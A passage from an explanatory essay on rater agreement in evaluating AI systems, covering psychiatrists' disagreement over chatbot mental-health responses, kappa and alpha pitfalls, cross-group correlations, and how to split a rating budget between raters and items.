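The intervals therefore indicate how well these three psychiatrists might agree on other responses, but not how well three other psychiatrists would agree, which is much more uncertain. If psychiatrists' levels follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half to six times the value estimated from three people. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three raters can't represent psychiatry. They call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. The paper's evidence supports that modest claim much better than the statement that even 1,000 experts wouldn't help.

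### What the average would mean

A reliable average may still be a poor standard. If Rater A gives a response a 4 on boundaries and Rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer with slightly over-directive advice. Neither psychiatrist thinks that describes the response, so a developer who took the average literally would train on a description that both experts reject. This is the best argument for the paper's claim that averages reflect nobody's judgment.

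The claim is less convincing when the developer only wants to know which of two responses is better. Rater C gave the same score to 332 responses, so C's ratings don't affect how the panel's averages rank those responses against one another. C gave the other 28 an average of about 3.6, which adds roughly half a point to their panel average. If those are the responses with explicit disclaimers, as the interview suggests, averaging preserves C's standard but turns it from a requirement into a moderate bonus.

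Level matters far more when the developer uses a cut-off. If a safety filter blocked every response that scored below 3 on boundaries, it would block no responses using Rater A's scores and at least 92% using Rater C's. The developer would have to decide whether an explicit disclaimer is required, and averaging the scores would only hide that decision.

Coyne's distinction between raters who supply evidence and raters who decide how a system should behave applies here too. When raters judge whether a response would make users less likely to seek treatment, their average may be the best available estimate, even if they come from different clinical traditions. But averaging their views on what a chatbot ought to do produces a policy that nobody proposed. The eight factors combine both kinds of question. The researchers would keep the outlooks separate rather than average them, but they can't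 tell from their data which disagreements are about policy and which are about facts.

### An expert panel three to five times as large

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, asked 15 Japanese counseling experts to judge 18 conversations between an AI counselor and an AI client. Between 8 and 10 experts rated each conversation, using scales based on motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. The experts had no calibration session.

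On four of the five scales, the single-rater ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26, much like the psychiatrists' results. The paper reports 0.79 to 0.84 for the averaged ratings, which assumes that all 15 experts rated every conversation. Nine experts typically rated each conversation, and for nine the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues warn against reading the higher figures as the reliability of their actual averages.

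The experts came from several professions, including psychology, medicine, nursing and social work, and they agreed poorly on individual conversations, but averaging their ratings still showed which instructions produced better counseling. In one comparison, the same language model played the counselor with either a one-line instruction or a detailed procedure for listening and asking questions. With the detailed procedure, the experts' average ratings on a five-point scale were 0.83 points higher for overall quality and 0.93 points higher for empathy, and both differences were statistically clear.

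On the fifth scale, the single-rater ICC was only 0.03, and the average of 15 experts had an estimated reliability of 0.30. This scale measures how well a counselor responds when the client argues against changing, but the simulated clients were compliant and hardly argued, so the experts had little to judge. An ICC is low whenever the real differences between items are small, even if the raters don't disagree on principle. Some of the psychiatrists' low figures could have the same cause, particularly for harm, where all their averages were close to 4 or above.

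Kiuchi and colleagues also describe earlier studies of motivational interviewing in which raters received 39 to 40 hours of formal training, compared with the psychiatrists' 90 minutes of calibration. Agreement on some scales was still only fair, so the psychiatrists could have had more training, but it wouldn't have guaranteed good agreement.

### Diagnosis with and without fixed rules

Psychiatrists disagreed about patients long before they evaluated chatbots. Jafari and colleagues cite the field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Kappa was only 0.28 for major depressive disorder, a result that critics of the trials have singled out, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*.

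The field trials measured whether a second assessment of the same patient led to the same diagnosis. Patients may have changed between assessments, or told one clinician something they didn't tell the other. The three psychiatrists in the chatbot study read identical text, which should have made agreement easier. But they had to imagine the user, and Rater B pointed out that each might imagine a different person.

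Fixed questions can lead to much higher agreement. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 for major depressive disorder when 60 people took the same structured interview twice. The patients and conditions differed from those in the field trials, so the format may not explain the whole gap. But the contrast suggests that a low kappa for depression can occur without incompatible ideas of what depression is.

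*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes an older case of disagreement between two professional traditions. In a project some fifty years ago, American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who more often diagnosed mood disorders. In response, later manuals included explicit criteria for each disorder to make diagnoses more consistent. Two psychiatrists can apply these criteria in the same way even if both think the criteria are wrong.

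### Clinicians who agreed about suicide risk

Researchers have since applied the same approach to chatbots. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), tested VERA-MH, an open-source method for evaluating how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians from the mental health company Spring Health rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. The five dimensions they rated included whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it directed the user to human help. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.82.

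Raters can therefore agree even when the topic is suicide. The clinicians had training and calibration before they started, and feedback after every 30 conversations. They also had much less discretion than the three psychiatrists, because they filled in a form of 30 specific items and the form's rules turned their answers into ratings. One rule covers the question that divided Raters A and C. It rates a chatbot that never tells the user it is an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm." A language model that used the same form reached an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority, which suggests that the form produced much of the agreement.

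The alpha of 0.77 also combines five dimensions with very different ratings. More than half of the ratings for confirming risk were "high potential for harm," compared with under 2% for detecting it. Alpha counts these differences between dimensions toward agreement, as the psychiatrists' pooled ICC does. Clinicians' agreement about conversations may therefore have been lower within any one dimension.

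Even with this form, the three clinicians were unanimous on only about 75% of the ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm." Bentley and colleagues note that a different answer to a single item can move a rating from one extreme to the other, so these splits may not reflect different clinical philosophies. They also warn that all six clinicians worked for the same company and may have shared its approach to risk. A harder test would be to give the form to clinicians who differ as much as Raters A and C, and ask them separately whether they agree with its rules.

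## What negative and near-perfect agreement between groups show

Suppose a developer recruits one panel of psychiatrists who share Rater A's outlook and another who share Rater C's. Both panels score the same responses, and the developer correlates their average scores. The correlation depends on how far the two outlooks agree, but also heavily on how many psychiatrists sit on each panel. The same two outlooks could produce a correlation of 0.39 with panels of three and nearly 0.9 with very large panels.

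### The correlation between two panel averages

Each rater's scores are scaled to have a variance of 1. The correlation is a between two raters in the first group, b between two raters in the second, and c between one rater from each.

The sum of k ratings from the first group has a variance of k + k(k − 1)a. Each of the k ratings contributes 1, and each rater's covariance with each of the k − 1 others contributes a. The sum for the second group has a variance of k + k(k − 1)b. There are k² ways to pair a rater from one panel with a rater from the other, so the covariance between the two sums is k²c. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation, which is the same for averages as for sums:

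r = kc / √((1 + (k − 1)a)(1 + (k − 1)b))

If the two groups are really one group, then a, b and c are equal and the expression becomes the Spearman–Brown formula. As k grows, the correlation approaches c/√(ab). The table shows results for raters who correlate at 0.2 within each group.

| Correlation across groups (c) | 1 rater each | 3 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
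| 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.50 |

Larger panels strengthen the correlation between the groups, whether it is positive or negative, but never change its sign. They can therefore make conflict between individuals look stronger than it is. If two large panels correlate at −0.5, two individuals from those groups would correlate at only −0.1, which nobody would notice over a few dozen items. Small panels can hide agreement. When c is 0.18, the two groups have nearly the same standard, but panels of three would correlate at only 0.39, and a developer might conclude that the groups judge quite differently.

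*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) contains figures that can be used to check the formula on real data. The study was meant to find out whether language models could replace people in scoring translations. Various models translated English sentences into another language and back. Three professional linguists and three small language models then scored 300 of the results from 1 to 5 for how much of the meaning had survived. The average correlation between two raters was 0.83 among the models, 0.71 among the linguists, and about 0.65 between a model and a linguist. For panels of three, the formula gives a correlation between the two panels' average scores of 3 × 0.65/√(2.66 × 2.42) = 0.77. The actual correlation was 0.78.

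Burkert and his co-authors call the models a reliable stand-in for human consensus, and point out that 0.78 is at least as high as the 0.71 between individual linguists. But 0.78 is a correlation between averages. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such linguists should correlate at 0.88 with the average of another three, so the models agreed with the linguists less than three more linguists would have. Even with larger panels, the correlation between models and linguists wouldn't exceed the limit c/√(ab), which is 0.85. The models seem to share a slightly different standard or a common error that the linguists don't.

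### The lowest possible agreement inside one panel

The correlation between two panels' average ratings can be as low as −1. Agreement within a single panel of three or more people can't fall nearly as far, because if A and B rank the items in opposite orders, and B and C do too, then A and C must rank them in the same order.

The same variance calculation gives the exact limit. If n raters have an average pairwise correlation of r̄, the sum of their scores has a variance of n + n(n − 1)r̄. A variance can't be negative, so

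r̄ ≥ −1/(n − 1)

The lowest possible average is −1 for two raters, −0.5 for three, −0.25 for five and −0.11 for ten. Krippendorff's alpha has nearly the same limit when computed from squared differences over many items. The three imaginary raters who always gave a 4, a 3 and a 2 had an alpha of −0.5, the lowest possible for three raters. The real psychiatrists' −0.203 was less than halfway from 0 to −0.5.

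Strongly negative coefficients are therefore possible only in very small panels. In a large panel, even total opposition between two equal camps gives a coefficient near zero. If 100 raters form two camps of 50, with identical ratings within each camp and exactly opposite ratings across camps, 2,450 pairs have a correlation of 1 and 2,500 have a correlation of −1, so the average is −0.01. A developer who saw only that average would probably conclude that the raters were guessing.

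Low positive values are also ambiguous. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, report an alpha of 0.098 for 43 people who judged the truth of political statements about COVID-19. Everyone may have agreed weakly with everyone else, but two camps of about equal size would also average about 0.10 if correlations were 0.25 inside each camp and −0.05 between them. The sign of alpha is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a panel is divided. Opposed camps can exist when alpha is positive and may be absent when it is negative, although He and colleagues follow the usual reading of negative alphas as a sign of systematic disagreement.

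He and colleagues also explain why small panels produce more extreme coefficients. They wanted to know whether a language model could replace one person in a group without changing the group's alpha, and they showed that the effect of a single replacement is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of raters. Each rater belongs to 2/n of the pairs, which is two-thirds in a panel of three but only about 5% in a panel of 43. When they replaced one of 19 film raters with random ratings, alpha fell from 0.199 to 0.164 on average. In a panel of three, one person rating at random would leave only one pair that could agree by more than chance.

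### Negative values without opposed standards

As with the psychiatrists, a difference in level can push alpha below zero. For two raters, a short calculation shows how large the difference must be. Suppose that both raters' scores have variance s², that they correlate at r, and that the raters' averages differ by d. Over many items, the average squared difference between their scores for the same item is 2s² − 2rs² + d². Weighted kappa compares this with the squared difference between one rater's score for any item and the other rater's score for any item, which is 2s² + d². Alpha draws both scores from a common pool. Half of those pairs come from one rater, so the expected difference is only 2s² + d²/2. Substituting these into the definitions gives

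weighted kappa = 2rs² / (2s² + d²)

alpha = (2rs² − d²/2) / (2s² + d²/2)

A difference between two raters' average scores can change the sign of alpha, but it can only shrink kappa toward zero. For example, if each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between raters is 0.3 and their averages are 1.5 points apart, weighted kappa is 0.14 and alpha is −0.17. At that correlation, any gap above 1.1 standard deviations makes alpha negative.

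Chance can also produce a negative correlation when raters score too few items. If two raters' true correlation is 0.2, their ratings of 20 items will correlate negatively about one time in five. With 100 items, this happens about one time in 50.

Item selection can also produce negative values. In the extreme case, if a developer keeps only the responses on which two raters gave opposite yes-or-no verdicts, the raters' agreement on those responses will be perfectly negative, however often they agree on others. Selection like this can happen in practice because developers often send disputed items for review. The other half of M-GATE has a milder version. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, some with grammatical errors, and kept those that at least two of a fixed set of language models had misjudged. Burkert and colleagues then asked 53 models which sentences were correct and scored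 each model by the correlation between its yes-or-no answers and the right ones. The best model reached 0.36, and the worst, Qwen 3-235B, scored −0.34.

The linguists didn't use Qwen 3-235B when they chose the sentences, so they hadn't picked items against it in particular. But it apparently makes the same kinds of mistakes as the models they did use, and their selection had filled the test with sentences that bring out those mistakes. This doesn't mean that the model has the rules of grammar backwards. The same thing could happen with people if a developer keeps the items that one group of raters got "wrong" and shows them to other raters with the same background.

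The remaining possibility is a real reversal, in which two groups prefer opposite things. Even this depends on the items they judge. Suppose one group likes detail and scores each response as its accuracy plus its length, while the other scores it as accuracy minus length. If accuracy and length vary independently, the covariance between the groups' scores is the variance of accuracy minus the variance of length. The same two groups therefore correlate at −1 on responses that differ only in length and at 1 on responses that differ only in accuracy. A statement that two groups "disagree systematically" is incomplete without a description of what they were judging.

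### Near-perfect values without a shared standard

Easy items raise agreement for the same reason, so a developer can increase the intraclass correlation just by adding items that differ more. If the variance between responses and the variance of the raters' errors are both 1, the coefficient is 0.5. Adding enough excellent answers and obvious gibberish to bring the variance between responses to 9 raises the coefficient to 0.9, even though the raters are no better at telling two decent answers apart.

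The choice of translations probably raised the correlation in the M-GATE comparison. Most translations score near the top of the scale in normal use, but Burkert and colleagues drew equal numbers from four bands of quality for the comparison with the linguists. They describe this as a more demanding test than normal use. However, it should make a high correlation easier to get, because the sample contains many more bad translations that every rater can recognize. They also warn that correlations within a single band will be low even if the raters agree closely, which reflects the same dependence on the spread of quality.

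A high correlation can also hide a difference in average scores. The models scored the translations 0.21 points lower than the linguists did on average. Burkert and colleagues argue that the same models judge every system, so a constant offset can't affect the ranking. But the offset varied by language, from 0.29 points for languages with the most online text to 0.35 for a middle group and zero for those with the least. Anyone who used the models' scores to compare languages would underestimate how much better the systems handle German than Tigrinya. The correlation with the linguists didn't reveal this, because it was between 0.77 and 0.80 in all three groups.

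Averaging is a more familiar cause of near-perfect agreement between groups. Suppose two panels have 100 raters each, and the ratings of any two people, whether in the same panel or not, correlate at only 0.2. The panels' average ratings will still correlate at 0.96.

Raters who talk before they score can also reach near-perfect agreement, as OpenAI's researchers did. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) disclose a less visible version of this in *Protection Is Not One Event*. They had 32 trained people sort 118 papers on the security of AI systems that look up documents, with two people filling in each of 34 fields for each paper. The median kappa across all fields was 0.94, but 15 of the fields were free text, such as rationales, and had a recorded kappa of exactly 1.00. Liu and colleagues explain that this value reflects an agreed text entry and isn't an independent estimate of reliability.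 Over the 14 fields with fixed categories, the median was 0.87.

The published table was reconstructed from a log of the two coders' disagreements. Where the log shows none, the table gives both coders the final agreed label, so any disagreement they settled without logging counts as agreement. The kappa of 0.87 may still be close to the truth, but a developer who wants to know how well two people agree has to save each person's labels from before they compared notes.

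### The kappa paradox

Raters can also agree on almost everything and still have a kappa of zero. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from tests of software that answers questions from a set of documents. In one test, which used *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, two people judged whether the passages the software retrieved supported each of 30 statements from the reference answers. One said all 30 were supported, and the other said 29 were.

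They agreed on 29 of 30 statements, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.967. The agreement expected by chance is 1 × 0.967 + 0 × 0.033, which is also 0.967. Kappa is therefore (0.967 − 0.967)/(1 − 0.967) = 0, and alpha is also 0. Kappa depends entirely on the one doubtful statement. It would have been 1 if the first person had also rejected that statement, and undefined (0/0) if the second person had accepted it.

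Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The usual remedy is a coefficient that defines chance agreement differently, such as Gwet's AC1. For two categories, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters put in one of the categories. This value falls as more of the ratings go to one category. Here π is 0.983, chance agreement is 0.033, and AC1 is 0.966.

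Another result in the same paper suggests that AC1 is not simply right and kappa wrong. Rehman and colleagues also tested a language model as a judge of whether statements in generated answers were supported. On 175 statements about an education policy document, the two people agreed with each other 95.4% of the time, and the model agreed with them 93.1% of the time on average. AC1 was 0.948 between the people and 0.926 between the model and the people. Rehman and colleagues describe the second value as very strong. Kappa was 0.615 between the people and −0.010 between the model and the people.

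The published figures imply that each person rejected about 11 of the 175 statements on average. A judge that accepted every statement would have matched them about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the model did. The model rejected some statements, but hardly ever the ones that the people rejected. This mismatch shows up in kappa but not in AC1. The judge is meant to find unsupported statements, so kappa is the more useful warning here, even though it was nearly meaningless for the 30 statements about *Alice*.

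The number of items each rater rejected and the number both rejected are more informative than any coefficient. For the policy document, the two people seem to have rejected about seven of the same statements. For *Alice*, the number was zero out of one, which is too little data to calculate a useful coefficient.

### The same faces in three cities

A low correlation between two groups may come from a real difference between them or from poor agreement within each group. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, tried to separate these two causes. They published nearly four million yes-or-no judgments of facial expressions in 38,499 videos. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest marked which of 30 emotions they saw in each face, or said they were unsure. All the raters used the same platform and form, and at most two people from each city judged any one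 video.

Wong and colleagues first calculated Cohen's kappa inside each city. Then they calculated a new coefficient, cross-kappa, which uses only pairs of judgments with one from each city:

κₓ = 1 − dₒ/dₑ

Here dₒ is the average disagreement between two judgments of the same video, one from each city. The expected disagreement dₑ is the same average, except that the two judgments can be of any videos. Like ordinary kappa, this measure allows each group its own rate of saying "yes". GRASP uses it to compare a demographic group with everyone else.

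To allow for unreliable raters in either city, Wong and colleagues divide cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two cities' own kappas, the same benchmark that served to compare OpenAI's 2019 raters with its researchers:

normalized κₓ = κₓ / √(κ₁κ₂)

This has the same form as c/√(ab), the limit of the two-panel formula. It estimates how closely the two cities' average judgments would correlate if each city had an unlimited number of raters. Charles Spearman proposed the same correction for ordinary correlations in 1904, and in this dataset his version and this one correlate at 0.99.

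| Label | Cities | Kappa in each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.597, 0.669 | 0.604 | 0.96 |
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.515, 0.518 | 0.471 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.121, 0.117 | 0.082 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.449, 0.636 | −0.034 | −0.06 |
| Shame | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.019, 0.438 | 0.212 | 2.31 |

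With 31 labels and three pairs of cities, there are 93 cross-kappas. The highest is for love and the lowest is for contentment, both between Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur. For love, being from different cities made almost no difference to agreement. For awe, the cross-kappa was 0.082, but two people in the same city hardly agreed any better. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from awe being hard to recognize, not from a cultural gap.

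Contentment is the opposite case, because raters agreed reasonably well within each city but not at all between the two. Kuala Lumpur seems to be the exception, since Mexico City and Budapest had a normalized value of 0.85 for the same label. The pattern was even stronger for contemplation. Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with each other at 0.745, but their cross-kappas with the other cities were only about 0.04. They evidently shared an understanding of the word that differed from the one people had elsewhere.

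Raters in Kuala Lumpur had the highest internal agreement on all 31 labels, so a developer who hired raters by that standard would have chosen them. This would have done no harm for sadness, where they agreed with raters in the other cities at about 0.5, but for contemplation the developer would have got very consistent labels that raters in the other two cities would disagree with.

Wong and colleagues attribute the negative value for contentment to estimation error. They also write that cross-kappa can't in theory fall below zero, which is incorrect. If each city says "yes" to half the videos, and one says "yes" exactly where the other says "no", the observed disagreement is 1, the expected disagreement is 0.5 and cross-kappa is −1. Estimation error may still explain a value as small as −0.034, but the rarity of the label makes this harder to tell. If both cities use a label on a share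 p of the videos and never on the same one, cross-kappa is −p/(1 − p), which is only about −0.05 for a label used on 5% of videos. So a slightly negative value for a rare label might be noise around zero, or it might mean that the two cities almost never applied the label to the same video.

### Why normalized values can exceed 1

A correlation of 2.31 is impossible, so the value for shame can't be taken literally. If the three coefficients were exactly right and came from the same items, c could never be greater than √(ab), at least in large groups whose members err independently. But all three are estimates, and error in the smallest one affects the result most. Mexico City's kappa for shame was 0.019. If it had been 0.05, the normalized value would have been 1.43 instead of 2.31, and at 0.10 it would have been 1.01. If the kappa had been zero or slightly below, which could easily happen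 by chance, the normalized value could not have been calculated.

Rearranging the inequality can show which estimate is wrong. If Kuala Lumpur's 0.438 and the cross-kappa of 0.212 are about right, Mexico City's true kappa should be at least 0.212²/0.438 = 0.10. The videos may explain part of the difference, since raters in each city judged a different subset and some subsets may have contained clearer cases of shame.

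Seven of the 93 normalized values are above 1. Three exceed it by 0.02 or less and can safely be read as "about 1". The values for shame and for pride, which reached 1.41 when Mexico City's kappa was 0.045, are unusable. Normalized values below 1 are just as uncertain when the reliabilities are this low, but they look plausible, so a reader is less likely to question them. The 0.90 for contemplation between Mexico City and Budapest comes from kappas of 0.051 and 0.120 and a cross-kappa of 0.071, so it would be unwise to cite it as evidence that the two cities see contemplation the same way.

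### Telling the causes apart

A developer with two groups of raters should first look at three correlations, one within each group and one between the groups. If all three are near zero, the raters are unreliable or the items hardly differ, and there is no reason yet to infer a difference between the groups. If the correlations within the groups are clearly positive and the one between them is near zero or negative, the groups probably apply different standards to these items. This comparison requires at least two raters from each group to rate the same items.

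Subtracting each rater's average from their scores shows whether alpha is negative because some raters score higher overall than others. In the example with an alpha of −0.17, this would raise alpha to 0.30. If alpha stays negative afterward, the raters are ordering the items differently.

Checking whether a disagreement between groups arose by chance requires new items, to see whether the same raters would disagree in the same way again, and new raters, to see whether other members of the groups would also disagree. Panels of three with a true correlation of −0.21 need about 84 items before a typical 95% interval excludes zero, and panels of ten with a true correlation of −0.36 need about 31. A developer who can't recruit more people can at least run GRASP's permutation test on the group labels.

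The new items should be an ordinary sample of what the system produces. If a negative correlation disappears on this sample, it came from how the original items were selected. If a near-perfect correlation disappears, the original items were probably too easy. Comparing only responses of similar quality is a quicker test for easy items, but the developer should expect a lower correlation there and also check how large the remaining score differences are.

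If two groups really have opposite preferences, their scores should also show an identifiable pattern. For example, if one group likes long answers and the other likes short ones, their scores should move in opposite directions as length increases, and the negative correlation should weaken or vanish among answers of equal length. When nobody can find such a pattern, and the result comes from three raters and a few dozen items, chance and differences in average score are much more likely explanations than opposed values.

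## How many raters, and how many items, a fixed budget should buy

A developer who can pay for 300 ratings could buy one rating for each of 300 responses, three for each of 100, or 100 for each of 3. The best split depends on what the developer wants to measure and on how many different people do the rating.

### Where more items stop helping

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model is better than an old one. Raters compare the two models' answers to each prompt on a scale from −3 (the old model's answer is much better) to +3 (the new model's answer is much better), and the developer averages the scores. The three variances behind the intraclass correlation also determine how uncertain this average is. Here, I is the variance between prompts, because the new model does better on some than on others. R is the variance between raters, because some people like the new model's style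 more than others. E is the remaining variance, from sources such as carelessness.

If n prompts get k ratings each and m people share the work equally, each prompt supplies 1/n of the ratings and each person supplies 1/m. The variance of the average is therefore

I/n + R/m + E/(nk)

More prompts reduce the item part, I/n, but only more people reduce the rater part, R/m. Any additional rating reduces the remainder, E/(nk).

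The table uses assumed values of 0.64 for I, 0.09 for R and 1 for E. The standard error is the square root of the total variance.

| Design | Ratings | Item part | Rater part | Remainder | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people rate all of 100 prompts | 300 | 0.0064 | 0.0300 | 0.0033 | 0.20 |
| 3 people rate all of 1,000 prompts | 3,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0300 | 0.0003 | 0.18 |
| 3 people rate all of 10,000 prompts | 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0300 | 0.0000 | 0.17 |
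| 30 people, 100 prompts, 3 ratings each | 300 | 0.0064 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 | 0.11 |
| 30 people, 300 prompts, 1 rating each | 300 | 0.0021 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 | 0.09 |

If the same three people do all the rating, collecting a hundred times as many ratings lowers the standard error only from 0.20 to 0.17. If people in general prefer the new model by 0.2 points, three people chosen at random will still prefer the old one about one time in eight, however many prompts they see. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for this if it treats the prompts as a sample but the raters as fixed. With 1,000 prompts, its standard error would be 0.03, so the result would look nearly certain even though it reflects only three people's taste.

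The problem is worse when raters score one model by itself, because R then includes differences in how severely they score. R was about 0.82 for the three psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries, so the average of three such raters has a standard error of at least 0.52 on a five-point scale, no matter how many responses they rate. Having the same people score both models cancels their general severity, but not their preference for one model's style.

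The last two rows of the table show that, with 30 people and 300 ratings, one rating on each of 300 prompts is better than three on each of 100. Spreading ratings over more items is better for any average when new items are free. If each new item costs cᵢ and each rating costs cᵣ, the best number of ratings per item is √(E·cᵢ/(I·cᵣ)). In this example, if a prompt costs as much as four ratings, the formula gives 2.5, so two or three ratings per prompt is best.

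### A thousand ratings or fewer

Models can also be compared by measures other than averages. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied measures that compare a model's answers with the raters' labels. It points out that the custom of collecting three to five ratings per item comes from research on training data, such as Snow and colleagues' work, not from research on evaluation.

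They used simulations because few datasets have enough ratings per item to test many designs. For each simulated item, they drew the share of people who would give each answer from a distribution fitted to real ratings. They then drew k answers for the human panel and k for model A from those shares, so A imitates people perfectly. Model B's answers came from those shares mixed with random noise (30% in the main results), which makes B worse. They repeated this 1,000 times for each design and compared the gap between A and B with the gap that would appear if the models were equally good.

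The five sets of ratings came from toxicity labels for social media comments, DICES-350, D3, and two questions about tweets on jobs. The table gives the smallest budget that was enough to show that B was worse at the usual 5% significance level, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the panel's. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's share of each answer and the panel's.

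| Data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on every dataset for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. The small budget is encouraging, but the designs are strange, since 1,000 ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet.

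So few items are enough in the simulation because B gives random answers at the same rate on every item. A real model may handle most prompts well and fail only on a few subjects, which a test of eight items would probably miss. The simulated job tweets are also too similar. For the first question, about 71% of people choose the most common answer under the fitted distribution, and that share has a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point between tweets. Real tweets surely differ more. Fewer ratings per item may also have passed at the same budgets, since the table shows only the best-performing number. Pandita and colleagues did not check their recommendations on newly collected ratings, which they say was beyond their budget.

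### The majority label or the spread of opinion

Accuracy and total variation favor opposite designs because extra ratings per item make it harder for accuracy, but easier for total variation, to detect a model that sometimes answers at random. Suppose 70% of people would call a certain response safe. Model A says "safe" 70% of the time. Model B replaces 30% of its answers with coin tosses, so it says "safe" 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64% of the time.

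With one human rating and one answer from each model, A matches the human 58% of the time and B 55.6%. With hundreds of ratings and answers, the most common answer is "safe" for the people and for both models, so both models have perfect accuracy, which hides B's fault. Total variation makes the fault clearer as the ratings increase, because A's distance from the human shares approaches 0 while B's approaches 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12.

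In one set of simulations with 2,500 toxicity ratings, A had higher accuracy than B in 86% of runs with one rating per item. This fell to 23% with 250 ratings on each of ten items, partly because there must have been many ties. On total variation, A did better than B in 86% of runs with one rating per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. So even by this measure, very large panels were hardly better than single ratings here.

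The recommendation changes again when the developer wants to estimate the size of the gap between the models. For total variation, confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight ratings per item. But the typical gap also changes with the number of ratings, so the narrowest interval isn't necessarily the most informative.

A developer should decide what to measure before deciding how many raters to hire. If a safety filter needs one verdict per response and the raters are all aiming at the same answer, the majority label is the right target, and the budget is better spent on rating more responses. If the raters represent groups that may differ, the developer may need to know how divided people are over each response. When opinion is evenly divided, the estimated share who say "unsafe" has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with a hundred.

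### Keeping track of individual raters

*Forest vs Tree* treats every rating as if it came from a new person, so its simulations leave out the rater part of the variance. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, put it back. They resampled real ratings in three ways:

- **S1** draws a set of items and one set of raters who judge them all. It suits DICES-350, where everyone rated every conversation.
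- **S2** draws raters separately for each item from the people who rated it, without tracking who they are.
- **S3** draws batches of items and one set of raters for each batch. It suits the toxicity data, where the same people rated a batch of 20 comments.

Model A again imitated the raters perfectly, and some of model B's answers were random. The table compares S2, which ignores who the raters are, with S1 for DICES and S3 for toxicity. Mean absolute error, like total variation, compares the shares of each answer.

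| Data and measure | Random answers in B | Ratings needed, identity ignored | Ratings needed, identity tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Tracking raters increased the required budget for toxicity up to fivefold. This figure is rough because Pandita and colleagues tried only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

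One rating per item was still the best design for measuring accuracy on the toxicity data, whether or not the simulation tracked raters. Those ratings can come from many people. Under S3, 2,500 comments are split into 125 batches, each with its own rater, so up to 125 people contribute. Under S1, the same people rate everything, so adding a person means adding a rating to every item. S1 is the fixed panel in the variance formula, which helps explain why the best number of ratings per conversation for mean absolute error on DICES rose from 40 under S2 to 100 under S1.

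The number of ratings required depends heavily on how researchers build the simulation. Even when neither study tracked raters, detecting the worse model by accuracy on DICES took 1,000 ratings in the 2025 study and 5,000 in the 2026 one. On the toxicity data, it took 2,500 in 2025 and 500 in 2026. A developer can use these studies to choose between kinds of design, but not to set a budget.

Pandita and colleagues also cut DICES to five raters, kept all the conversations, and reran the simulations as if those five were the whole dataset. The results then looked much like those for the toxicity data, and the researchers suggest this may be because both datasets have few raters. If so, one rating per comment may have seemed sufficient for toxicity partly because that dataset has too few raters per comment to show how much opinions vary. A simulated panel of 100 drawn from five people only repeats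 the same five opinions. A developer who plans a large study from a five-person pilot could, for the same reason, underestimate how many raters each item needs.

### Panels of three, five, seven and ten

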